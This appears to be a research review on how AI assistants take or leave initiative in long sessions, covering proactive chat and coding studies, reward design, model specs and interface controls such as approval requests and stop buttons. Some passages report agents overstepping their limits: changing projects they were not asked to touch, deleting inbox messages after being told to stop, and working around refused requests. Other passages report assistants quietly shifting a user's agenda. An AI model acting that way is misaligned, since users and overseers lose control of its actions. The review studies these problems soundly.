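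That reading is quite uncertain. In about a quarter of the conversations the researchers checked, the first prompt didn't match the stated purpose, and students who selected code generation often asked about the language anyway. Each version had only seven to nine teams, so a few teams with unusual habits could produce such a difference. The researchers say its cause is unclear.

About two-thirds of the students with the proactive version used its suggested questions or rewritten prompts, but they did so less as the project went on. If accepting suggestions made people increasingly dependent on them, one would expect use to rise. The researchers think students may have learned to manage without the suggestions. Students also did most of their development work early, which could explain part of the decline.

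### Assigned roles and real shifts

| Study | What the researchers compared | Main results | Time with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues, car features | Questions and rewriting by the model | Both improved quality; questions led to more diversity, ownership and effort | About 8 minutes |
| Maier and colleagues, student products | The same, plus repeated choices between the model's ideas | All three improved quality; repeated choices led to the least ownership | One short task |
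| *LLM Asks, You Write* | Writing by the person and by the model | More agency and ownership when the person wrote, with similar workload | Writing tasks, then a follow-up after two days |
| Hu and colleagues | Instructions from people and from GPT-5 | Drawings improved under people and got worse under GPT-5 | Up to 15 rounds |
| Luo and colleagues | Help on request and after a chosen pause | Similar progress; weak evidence of better ratings for the timer | About 30 minutes |
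| *Need Help?* | Proactive and ordinary chat assistants | Proactive help could improve productivity and experience | 20 minutes with each |
| Pu and colleagues | Three versions of Codellaborator | Proactive help was efficient but disruptive; a visible cursor reduced disruption | One study session |
| Li and colleagues | Games in which the person or the model was closer to the target | Stronger models usually involved the person when the person was closer | Up to 10 turns per game |
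| *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* | Plain, context-aware and proactive chatbots | Similar conversation lengths; proactive version more helpful at first | Four months |

Most of these studies were too short to show the lead gradually passing from one partner to the other, and they were not designed to show it. In the experiments by Maier and colleagues, people in the model-led mode never had the lead during the main stage of development, so they could not lose it. The assigned mode caused their lower ownership. The bus-report user began with the lead and gave it up over several hours. An experiment can show such a shift only if both partners are free to lead.

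The student project came closest to tracking a shift in initiative, because it lasted for months and let students ignore the suggestions. But the researchers counted prompts, stated purposes and survey answers, and did not record who decided what each team would build next. Nixon and colleagues also followed student teams for weeks, but kept the agent's role the same throughout.

Sarraf and Iden (2026), in *Agency Over Time*, propose a longer experiment in which people use a writing assistant for a business consulting task over four weeks. Four groups will differ in whether the user or the assistant starts the interactions, and in whether users have little or much ability to direct and configure the assistant. They expect people to feel more agency when they start the interactions themselves, and therefore to value the assistant's output more. They also expect that being able to steer the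 assistant will reduce the psychological drawbacks of letting it start them. They have published the design but no results.

This experiment could show whether people get used to an assistant that starts interactions or become more annoyed by it. But because the experiment assigns who starts, it would need another measure to detect a shift in who sets the agenda. For example, the researchers could ask each participant for a plan in the first week, then check in the fourth week how much of the finished work came from that plan and how much from the assistant's proposals.

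## Dialogue rules and training that keep the user in the lead

Maier and colleagues decided in advance whether their model would ask questions or write the ideas itself. An ordinary chat assistant makes a similar choice at the end of every reply. Its developer can influence that choice through written instructions or training, and either method can give the user more or less of the lead.

### Five ways to end a reply

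Suppose the bus-report user asks for a table of last year's passenger figures. The assistant makes the table and adds that Route 4 lost the most riders. It can end the reply in five ways.

| Ending | Last words of the reply | Dialogue initiative | Task initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | "Route 4 lost the most riders." | User | User |
| Ask an open question | "What would you like to do next?" | User, once she answers | User |
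| Ask for a missing fact | "I used the calendar year. Did you mean the school year?" | Assistant, for one exchange | User |
| List options | "Next I could cover fares, night buses or two neighboring towns. Which would you like?" | Assistant | Assistant, though the user picks |
| Propose one step | "Shall I write a section on fares?" | Assistant | Assistant |

If the assistant stops, the user keeps control under the 1990 rules, because the table answers her request. But she also has to work out the next step alone, and someone who doesn't know what the assistant can do may get stuck. OpenAI presumably had such users in mind when it promised fewer "dead ends."

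An open question invites the user to lead, but under the 1990 rules a user who replied "The night buses" would count as following the assistant. Chu-Carroll and Brown's scheme fits this case better because it treats an open request for ideas as handing over both kinds of initiative.

When the assistant asks for a missing fact, it chooses the subject for one exchange, but the answer improves the table the user wanted. Some of these questions contain a hidden proposal. For example, "Which fare increases should the new section cover?" presupposes a section that nobody requested. To detect such proposals, it helps to check whether the question would still make sense if the user had turned down all of the assistant's suggestions.

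A list lets the user choose, but the assistant decides what goes on it. The list in the table includes the night buses, so it could have brought the conversation back to her third topic. A list of fares, neighboring towns and ticket machines would probably have moved the conversation further away from it.

An assistant takes the most initiative when it proposes a single step, but the effect on the agenda depends on where that step comes from. The assistant could also have written, "The night buses are the last topic in your outline. Shall I start on them?" By Chu-Carroll and Brown's definition, it would have taken the task initiative, but the user's agenda would have stayed the same. An assistant can keep the work moving without taking over the agenda if it proposes steps from the user's own plan first.

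Researchers have tested only parts of this comparison. In Maier and colleagues' study, the questions that improved ideas came with facts and analogies that may have helped by themselves. Karnam and colleagues counted offers and clarifying questions together. The table's entries follow from the definitions of initiative, so they can't show which ending serves users best.

### Keeping track over a long session

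The user lost the night buses over a whole afternoon, so a better ending to one reply might not have saved them. Three further rules address the longer session: restate the user's goal, mark which proposals came from the assistant, and return to topics the user left open. After finishing the section on fares, an assistant that followed all three might write:

"You asked for a report on passenger figures, daytime routes and night buses. The first two have drafts. I suggested the section on fares, and you accepted it. We haven't started on the night buses."

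This message is a summary with no question or offer. Both older coding schemes treat such a summary as passing the lead to the listener, so the user gets the initiative back along with the information she needs to use it.

An assistant can change the user's goal when restating it. After a few summaries, "a report on the bus service" might become "a report on how the bus service compares with its neighbors". Keeping the user's original words and listing later additions separately would make such a change easier to spot.

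The evidence for the second rule is indirect. In the grass-stain test, assistants often stored ignored proposals as confirmed. A label showing who proposed something and whether the user agreed would at least preserve the difference between ignored and confirmed proposals. The most relevant result for the third rule comes from Oh and colleagues' simulated weeks, in which agents rarely said they were putting off the less urgent task. If an assistant never says it has postponed a task, the user is less likely to notice when it fails to return to it. These findings show why the rules might help, but they are weaker evidence than a trial of an assistant that follows them.

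The third rule also requires the assistant to take the dialogue initiative, because it has to remind the user about the night buses. If she dropped the topic on purpose, she can say so in one sentence, and the assistant can record her answer and leave the matter alone.

### Coaches that leave the plan to the client

*GPTCoach* (2024) describes a health coaching chatbot for people who want to exercise more, a fuller example of a program that leads the conversation while the person makes the plan. It uses motivational interviewing, a counseling method in which the counselor draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of arguing for change. Under the design principles, the coach should avoid prescribing and judging, and should fit its advice to the client's circumstances.

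A chain of prompts keeps the chatbot on its coaching program, so it takes much of the initiative in the dialogue, but its non-prescriptive style is meant to leave decisions about exercise to the client. This division resembles Maier and colleagues' question mode.

The researchers hired trained coders to judge how well the conversations followed motivational interviewing, and compared the coach's replies with those GPT-4 would have given. People who tried the coach in a single laboratory session found its guidance personal and practical, and felt comfortable sharing their concerns. The coding scheme measures whether a conversation fits the counseling method, which is related to who leads but not the same. One session also can't show whether clients would still make their own plans after a month.

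*Bloom* (2025) tested a coaching chatbot for longer, in a mobile app that also had established tools for changing habits. In a four-week field study, 54 people used the app either with or without the language-model chatbot. Those with the chatbot reported more enjoyment, more self-confidence and a greater sense of agency in managing their exercise goals, but they didn't exercise more than the others in the short term. Across both groups combined, the number of people who reached the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week doubled.

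The result is evidence that a chatbot can start conversations about people's goals without weakening their sense of running their own lives. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the non-prescriptive style, because the comparison group had no language model. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to compare this coach with one that has the same abilities but tells people what to do.

### A hidden instruction

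A developer can also change who leads the conversation by adding a single sentence to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation, which users normally don't see. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts from a study in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Some participants talked with a model that had information about them, and others with one that didn't.

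One part of the prompt told the model to "allow the user to guide the conversation" and to avoid leading questions and strong suggestions about what to discuss. Another told it to offer a new perspective or "propose a next step to actively move the conversation forward." It also told the model not to ask a question every turn unless the conversation needed one, and to propose a new subject if the user seemed to be running out of things to say.

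The first instruction gives the user the lead, but the second tells the model to take it repeatedly. In the bus-report session, a model that prioritized the first might stop after the table, while one that prioritized the second would offer the section on fares. Someone reading only the conversation could easily mistake that offer for the model's own habit, when the developer had ordered it.

Every group in the study received both instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what effect either one had. Over the five days, participants in all groups became more inclined to take the model's advice, but there is no reason to attribute this to the instruction to propose next steps in particular.

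The first day's results do hint that a prompt's wording matters. One group was assigned a model that could remember earlier sessions. On that day it had nothing to remember, but its prompt still contained instructions for personalizing replies. People in this group were less inclined to take the model's advice than people whose model had no such instructions (*d* = −0.35). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the difference in prompts may explain the gap. The instructions concerned personalization and didn't directly address next steps, but they apparently changed how people responded to advice, even though no one saw them.

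### Rewarding the whole conversation

Training shapes what a model does when no instruction covers the case. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge answers and the model learns to produce the kinds they prefer. If people judge one answer at a time, a complete draft can easily look better than a question, even when the question would have led to a better report. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach rewards models too little for clarifying vague requests.

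Their method rewards a reply for where the conversation is likely to go. A second language model plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see, and continues the conversation for a few turns after the reply. Software scores the resulting conversation, and the reply's reward is the expected score over such continuations:

score = task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success compares the result with a reference, such as the correct answer to a math problem. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1. For interactivity, another language model rates the conversation from 0 to 1 on qualities such as how engaging it is.

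In an invented example, the bus-report user asks for a chapter on last year's losses without saying which year she means. A rater who sees only the next reply might give a full chapter 0.9 and a question about the year 0.4. In the simulated continuations, the user has to have the chapter rewritten, so writing it immediately scores 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.4. If the model asks first, the chapter is right the first time, and asking scores 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.9. A model trained on the simulated scores therefore learns to ask, while one trained on the rater's scores learns to write immediately.

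Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, in several ways with these rewards. They tested it with simulated users on writing documents and solving coding problems and hard math problems. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions, and the version whose training continued with newly simulated conversations.

| Task | Success: original, prompted, trained | Thousands of tokens per conversation | Interactivity, 0 to 100 |
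|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target article) | 32.2, 35.0, 36.8 | 2.49, 2.18, 2.00 | 46, 62, 92 |
| Code (programs that passed the tests) | 9.3%, 11.0%, 13.0% | 1.59, 1.51, 1.31 | 22, 34, 52 |
| Math (correct answers) | 11.0%, 12.5%, 16.5% | 3.40, 2.90, 2.37 | 44, 46, 60 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the trained model needed less text to do better work. The paper reports average improvements over the prompted model of 18.5 percent in success and 46.3 percent in interactivity. These are relative gains, and in absolute terms success rose by only two to four points. The interactivity figure is slightly too high because the math comparison uses the original model instead of the prompted one. Using the prompted model throughout gives an average of about 44 percent.

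Interactivity rose most, but some of that rise was expected because the training directly rewarded a similar rating. The comparison of rewards on the document task is more informative. Looking ahead one to three turns worked better than any of the three rewards based on the immediate reply. One of those three combined task success with efficiency and interactivity, as the full method does, so simulating future turns seems to have helped in itself.

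The researchers also had 201 online workers write documents with unnamed assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time. Workers commented that the ordinary models mostly agreed with them, while the trained one offered useful questions and suggestions.

That last finding shows why CollabLLM's training doesn't necessarily keep the user in the lead. The method rewards whatever makes the conversation succeed. In the paper's example, the model asks about the tone of an article, which leaves the task initiative with the user, but it also suggests adding anecdotes, which takes the initiative away. A rating for engagement may favor either behavior, and it could also favor the follow-up offers that changed the bus report.

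The simulated user also has a fixed goal. If it wanted a chapter on night buses, a finished document without one would score badly, which is a safeguard against losing the user's agenda. But a simulated user that remembers its goal will probably complain when the chapter is missing, while the bus-report user forgot her goal. Her loss also happened over a whole afternoon, so a simulation that looks only a few turns ahead would miss it. Training for long sessions would need simulated users who forget topics and accept attractive offers, and a score that still counts their original plan.

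Later training, such as Fu and colleagues' for PRISM, has also taught models when to hold back from speaking, whereas CollabLLM is mainly about what the assistant says on its turn.

### When questions become a burden

One objection to these approaches is that people ask assistants for help because they want less to do. A user who requests a table and gets three questions about its columns may reasonably wish the assistant had just made it. Maier and colleagues' question mode took considerably more mental effort than the model-led mode. Wu and colleagues found that the model prompted to ask questions sometimes asked unnecessary ones, which disrupted the conversation.

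Frequent questions can also make the user's answers worse. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after handling many requests. Similarly, a user who has answered ten trivial questions may say "yes" to the eleventh without noticing that she has agreed to add a chapter. The questions have then taken effort to answer without keeping her in charge.

One reply is that a good question saves more work than it causes. The workers who used CollabLLM's trained model finished sooner, and in the simulations even the model that was only prompted used less text than the original. Answering a short question also takes less effort than reading a long draft built on a wrong guess. This argument is strong only when the work that follows the question is large, as Horvitz's threshold for asking also implies.

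The assistant can also often state its assumption and carry on. If it writes "I used the calendar year," the user can correct the table, or ignore the note if the choice doesn't matter to her. But she may overlook the note, as pilots overlooked changes they had no reason to expect. Stating an assumption therefore suits details that are easy to reverse, but the assistant should ask before dropping one of her three topics. Oh and colleagues' participants forgave a needless question much more readily than an action they hadn't approved, which supports these priorities.

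The objection is convincing against a rule that every reply must end with a question, but less so against asking rarely, about things only the user can decide. An assistant that simply stops when the work is clear puts no burden on the user.

### Testing support for human agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures how far assistants support human agency, which is broader than initiative. It has six dimensions:

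- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding the manipulation of users' values
- correcting misinformation
- deferring important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

Language models generate and check the simulated user requests, and also grade the assistants' responses.

The assistants tested in 2025 gave low to moderate support overall, but the level varied widely by developer and dimension. Anthropic's models gave the most support on average but the least on avoiding value manipulation. The overall ranking would therefore have misled a buyer who wanted an assistant to leave personal values alone.

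The results also suggest that models don't automatically get better at supporting agency as they become more capable or better at following instructions. This fits CollabLLM's finding that models get better at asking questions when training rewards the later effects of those questions. Developers have replaced the 2025 models, so the ranking is a poor guide to current products. The mismatch between the average and the individual dimensions is still a reason to look at the separate scores of any later model.

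Only some of the six dimensions concern who leads, most directly clarifying questions and deferred decisions. An assistant can correct a false statement about bus fares, for example, without affecting the agenda. A test that scores responses individually would also miss the bus-report user's problem. Each reply might score well because the assistant asked before writing each new section, but the report would still end up without the night buses.

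### What OpenAI and Microsoft want from their models

Developers have begun to write rules about agency for their own models. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI wanted models to give users what they need to make their own informed decisions. For agents, though, OpenAI expected the model to fill in unspecified details itself while controlling side effects, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). People often delegate so that they don't have to specify every detail, but filling in details is also how the agent in the earlier example reduced the night buses to a paragraph.

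OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including facilitating human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

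An assistant could easily use this kind of judgment as a reason to take the lead, and the new text addresses that danger. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" by privately deciding what someone really wants. The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made." This rule would prohibit what the assistants did in the grass-stain test.

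The protection has limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. A company building a product on the model could presumably tell it to propose a next step in every reply, as the prompt in *Tailored to you* did. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The bus report would be a better example because every offer in it was reasonable.

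Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct is meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, and should guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

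These rules mainly protect authority, whereas OpenAI's passage on judgment comes closer to protecting initiative. The bus-report user could have stopped her assistant at any moment, so a guaranteed right to stop it would have changed nothing. Both documents also describe intended behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Microsoft had not used its draft in training at the time of publication.

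Even a model that followed OpenAI's Spec perfectly might have offered the chapter on fares. By Mowshowitz's account, under the Spec, the model should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity she might want. The check leaves the decision to her, but it is also a follow-up offer, and the assistant still chooses which opportunities she hears about.

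## Interface controls over the assistant's initiative

Interface controls let the user decide how much initiative an assistant takes, and change that while working, whereas instructions and training leave the decision to the developer. LookOut's user could call up the program or dismiss it with a click. An assistant that also plans and acts needs more controls, because the user may want to limit when it speaks, what it works on and what it does without approval, and to redirect it partway through a task.

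| Control | What the user decides | What the assistant still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for timing and role | When it may speak, and what kind of help it offers | What it suggests |
| Shared plan | The steps, their order and who does each | The first draft, and how to carry out its own steps |
| Choice of context | Which parts of the conversation the model sees | Which of those parts it relies on |
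| Approval requests | Whether a proposed action goes ahead | Which actions it proposes, and what it leaves out |
| Progress reports and a stop button | Whether the work continues | What it reports |

### When the assistant may speak

In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) had 16 people at a large software company set up their own proactive assistants and write with them for a week. The researchers were from Google DeepMind and Cornell University.

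Participants gave each "partner" a role, such as finding evidence or arguing the other side. They chose which events could prompt it: a pause in typing, the end of a sentence or a text selection. They also described when they would want its help. One partner, for instance, was supposed to supply facts about Indian customers when the writer discussed India. After each chosen event, a language model compared these descriptions with the draft and the writer's recent typing, then picked one or two partners, or none.

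A partner first appeared as a small tag beside the text. The tag faded after 15 seconds if the writer kept typing. Clicking it opened a suggestion in the form of a question. The writer could then think about the question, discuss it with the partner or press "Help Me Write" to have the model change the draft.

| Event before the offer | Offers | Ignored | Opened, but the writer did the writing | Writer asked the model to write |
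|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |
| All events | 1,100 | 58% | 20% | 22% |

The partners made roughly one offer a minute, and writers ignored most of them. Ignoring a tag took no effort, so the offers bothered people less than one might expect. Participants rated the timing 7.9 out of 10 on average. Pauses were the least reliable signal, since a writer who stops typing may be stuck or may be thinking hard. The system also missed some good moments to offer help, and one participant recalled wanting a partner to "pop in" when none did.

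These settings control the assistant's timing much better than its influence on the agenda. An assistant with a suitable role and good timing could still shift the agenda by suggesting a chapter on fares. Writers who asked the model to write kept 84 percent of its text. One participant thought the button shouldn't always be available because "we are prone to just maybe always click it."

A partner can also help users keep track of their agenda. One participant liked being told when the text was drifting off track, because it made them consider whether the goal had changed. The bus-report user could have set up a partner to alert her whenever a topic in her outline had no draft, but she would have had to foresee that she might forget one. Participants tried to anticipate such problems by imagining the finished piece or recalling what they usually found difficult. They used 35 of their 54 partners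 in only one session, which suggests that people would have to repeat much of this planning for each new piece of work.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare the partners with a version that lacked these settings, so the fading tags or the wording of the questions may have helped as much as the settings to make the offers tolerable. The average session also lasted only 17 minutes, which is too short to show whether writers would keep to their own plans over an afternoon.

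### A plan that both partners can edit

A shared plan gives the user more direct control over the work. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) builds one into the kind of document where researchers keep their project notes. The user highlights a question, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it. She picks one, edits its steps like any other bulleted list, and assigns each step to the agent or herself.

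The agent can run the steps one at a time or continue until it reaches a step assigned to her. She can also correct a result, for example by adding a paper that the agent missed, and have it redo the later steps. In the bus-report session, she could have moved the night buses to the top of the plan and kept the choice of neighboring towns for herself. An unfinished step would also have stayed visible in the list instead of scrolling out of sight as it would in a chat.

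Sixteen researchers tried both Cocoa and an ordinary chat assistant on questions from their own projects. Both used the same underlying agent. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer and no harder to use. The chat assistant had neither a visible plan nor a way to run single steps, so the comparison can't show which of these features helped. It also measured how well people felt they could steer, which is different from whose ideas ended up in the plan. In a separate week-long trial, seven researchers valued being able to divide the work explicitly.

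*Magentic-UI* (2025) applies the same approach to an agent that uses a web browser. The user and the agent agree on a plan and can both work on the task as it runs, while "action guards" require the user's approval before risky actions. In a small study, participants supervised three tasks at once. Some said long waits would matter less if they could do something else, knowing that the guards would stop the agent when necessary.

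*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a study in which researchers watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI on tasks that sometimes caused errors. If a participant changed the task partway through, the researchers changed their definition of a correct result to match. That is a fair way to judge whether the agent did what the user finally wanted, but it could also count the bus report as a success.

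Taking part in the work also requires effort. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) varied how much people were involved in an agent's planning and in carrying out the plan. According to Feng and colleagues, the study found that helping to carry out the plan could considerably improve the agent's performance but demanded a lot of mental effort.

A plan drafted by the agent may also anchor the user, keeping her later decisions close to the first version she saw. She can easily judge whether each listed step is sensible, but to notice a missing step she has to remember her own goals. If the agent's draft had covered the passenger figures, daytime routes and fares, she might have reworded all three steps without thinking of the night buses.

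The evidence for anchoring is indirect. In the model-led conversations Maier and colleagues read, most people kept the model's version of their idea, whereas Claude Code users often rejected the plans it proposed. Neither result shows how often people overlook something a plan leaves out. Researchers could measure this by comparing plans people write before seeing the agent's draft with plans they make by editing that draft.

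Cocoa lets the user choose among several plans, which may weaken the influence of any one draft, though the same agent writes them all. Cocoa also replaces later steps that the user's edit has made incoherent, which could strengthen that influence. This saves her effort, but changing one step can bring in several more of the agent's ideas, and she then has to check that the new plan still includes her own.

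### Choosing what the model works from

*Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Contextify, a system that lets users directly change the conversation a model works from. It shows an ordinary chat beside a map of all the messages. The user can edit any message, even one the model wrote, or exclude it so that the model no longer takes it into account.

She can also start a branch from any message. The branch includes the main conversation up to that point, but what happens there doesn't affect other branches. The software sometimes suggests a branch when the subject changes, but creates it only if she agrees. The bus-report user could have tried out the offered section on fares in a branch, without adding it to the report, and then returned to a main conversation that still followed her outline.

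Six people used Contextify and ChatGPT for 15 minutes each to design hardware products. One participant kept the goal fixed while moving particular constraints in and out. Another opened branches for side questions so they wouldn't "contaminate the whole conversation." The researchers concluded that people felt more in control mainly because they could see what the model was using, and less because they could change it.

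Participants differed in how much of the organizing they wanted to do. Three preferred to leave most of it to the AI. One said they often forgot to branch unless reminded, so a control meant for the user may go unused unless the assistant brings it up.

Participant P1 worried that an overly proactive AI would turn people into validators who only click "accept." He asked, "shouldn't I be the one figuring that out," and feared ending up with an "empty head." A person who only validates would have complete authority but almost no initiative. P1's fear is not a measured effect, but Hu and colleagues' drawing experiments also suggest that choosing can't fully replace giving the instructions. Another participant wanted to be able to set a suggestion aside in a separate branch for now, instead of accepting or rejecting it.

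The system has some limits. Users can control which messages the model receives, but they can't tell which of those it uses. Excluding old messages can also remove something important. If the bus-report user tidied up the conversation by switching off her first request, the model would also lose the information about night buses. For short tasks, participants thought managing the context wasn't worth the effort.

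### Why approving every action doesn't protect the agenda

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the most direct test of approval requests. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

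One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model automatically allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven extra ones, for people to decide. People in the last group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | User sets rules |
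|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Even people who saw every action approved 40 percent of the extra ones, or nearly three per person. They let the agent call the airport in 88 percent of cases and post publicly that they were traveling in 21 percent. The group with rules blocked even less, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. People in all three groups said they felt highly in control.

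Many of these approvals may have been reasonable. Someone can be glad that an agent called the airport even if she hadn't thought of it. But as in the bus report, she can keep her authority and approve sensible additions one by one without ever deciding that she wants all of them.

The experiment involved no real money or messages, which probably made people more willing to approve. Yan also recruited some members of the group with rules later and did not assign them randomly. The main gap concerning the agenda is that the agent only added work. Dropping a topic, as happened to the night buses, triggers no approval request.

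Permissions leave a similar gap, because an agent can stay within them and still do more than the user asked. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One practitioner had given an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change a single project, and the agent changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and rewritten part of the documentation.

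Better approval requests would help with some of this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in current products show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents with agents. In 80 reports, the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. These figures come only from incidents, so they don't show how often approval works.

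*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends showing the software's own warning above the model's description, since a model may describe a dangerous command in calm terms. That should make approval safer, but a danger warning wouldn't flag a harmless, unrequested chapter on fares. To protect the user's agenda, the approval request would also have to state whether the user asked for the action. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user intended.

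An agent could also ask the user to approve a whole plan. She would get fewer requests, and she could see the order of the work and might notice a missing topic. But she would be reviewing the agent's draft, with the same risk of anchoring.

Asking for permission more often is unlikely to solve the problem. A third of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or time pressure instead of a lasting preference. An assistant that learned from such approvals could take more initiative because its user had stopped reading the requests.

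### Following the work and changing its course

Users can redirect an agent before it finishes only if they know what it is doing. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) gives the example of an agent that plans a vacation by searching the web, emailing hotels and making the booking. A user who can follow these steps can change the plan before the agent books the wrong trip.

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested progress reports with 45 people in a simulated car. In one task, the assistant had to find a contact's address in an email, check the car's battery and add a charging stop if needed. One version stayed silent until it had finished, while the other announced its planned steps and results as it went. Each person tried both versions, in tasks that took 26 or 45 seconds.

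The reports made the assistant seem much faster (an effect size of 1.01) and moderately improved the overall experience (0.54). They also raised trust somewhat (0.38) and slightly reduced the reported workload (−0.26), mainly because people felt less frustrated.

Participants in the experiment read their requests from a screen, and the assistant followed a fixed script. They could not change its course, so the experiment did not measure who led. They still rated the assistant higher on a scale covering control and predictability when it gave progress reports. People can evidently feel more in control just because they know what is happening. The experiment did not test whether they would use that information to redirect the work.

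Participants interviewed by Kirmayr and colleagues wanted a way to mute the assistant. Many also wanted fewer reports once it had proved reliable, though they still expected it to ask when a request was ambiguous. Shorter reports make sense for a familiar route. For a long document, they could hide a change of topic when the user has stopped checking closely, so reports should probably still mention any departure from the user's plan even when they omit routine steps.

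Built-in checkpoints let the user act on what she sees. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at intermediate steps with the usual practice of checking only the final result. Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks, which can catch an early mistake before later work depends on it. A checkpoint after the first chapter would have been a good time to ask the bus-report user whether she still wanted to follow her outline.

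A user might also want to step in between checkpoints. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69 percent of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working. But typing "stop" isn't always enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A dependable stop control therefore has to work through the software that runs the agent, without relying on the model to obey a message.

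Stopping should also cancel any open approval requests. Otherwise the user might later click "allow" on an old request and start an action she thought she had stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that the software refuse such late answers. The software should also tell the model that nobody rejected the action, so that the model doesn't mistake the cancellation for the user's refusal.

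A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One practitioner turned down several requests from Codex while debugging a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new method was consistent with the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach. If the bus-report user refused to let an agent download a table of fares, the agent might reasonably look for the same figures elsewhere. To keep the chapter out of her report, she would need a way to reject the chapter itself.

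## When handing over the lead harms the user

Interface controls help users who want to keep the lead, but others may have good reasons to give it up. The bus-report user might know little about public transport and welcome help from an assistant that knows more. Whether handing over the lead harms her depends largely on whether she knowingly agreed to it, whether she can undo the results, and whether the decisions call for expertise or for her own values. Estimating missing winter passenger numbers takes expertise, but whether the report should defend the night buses depends on what she cares about, even if the assistant knows more about transport.

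### The case for letting the assistant lead

The simplest argument for handing over the lead is that it saves effort. In Maier and colleagues' first experiment, people in the model-led mode worked less hard than people without assistance and still produced better ideas. A long report involves hundreds of small decisions, and few deserve the user's attention. The argument works well for choices she can easily reverse, such as the type of chart, but badly for deciding the report's purpose, because she may have to redo everything if the assistant gets that wrong.

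People also let human experts lead, as the apprentices did in the pump task. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of a doctor, who controls both the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. This control gives the doctor the power to do harm, but a patient loses nothing by deferring to a doctor who acts in her interest. Medicine limits the danger with ethical training and a principle of patient autonomy. Developers' rules for assistants are newer, and models don't yet follow them fully.

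The philosophy paper *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should weigh even a very accurate AI's recommendation together with all their other evidence, rather than let it replace their own judgment. This would keep them thinking about the question, which should slow the loss of their own expertise. On this view, the bus-report user could reasonably give the assistant's advice on statistics a lot of weight, but she should give its choice of chapters less, since she has most of the evidence about what she wants.

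A third argument is that the choice to hand over the lead belongs to the user. Some of Koyuturk and colleagues' learners told ChatGPT to ask the questions, and it would be odd to say that ChatGPT harmed them by doing so. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not a harm in itself. But consent covers only what a person understood when she gave it. The bus-report user agreed to a section on fares and later to a comparison with other towns, but nobody asked her whether the assistant should plan the rest of the afternoon's work.

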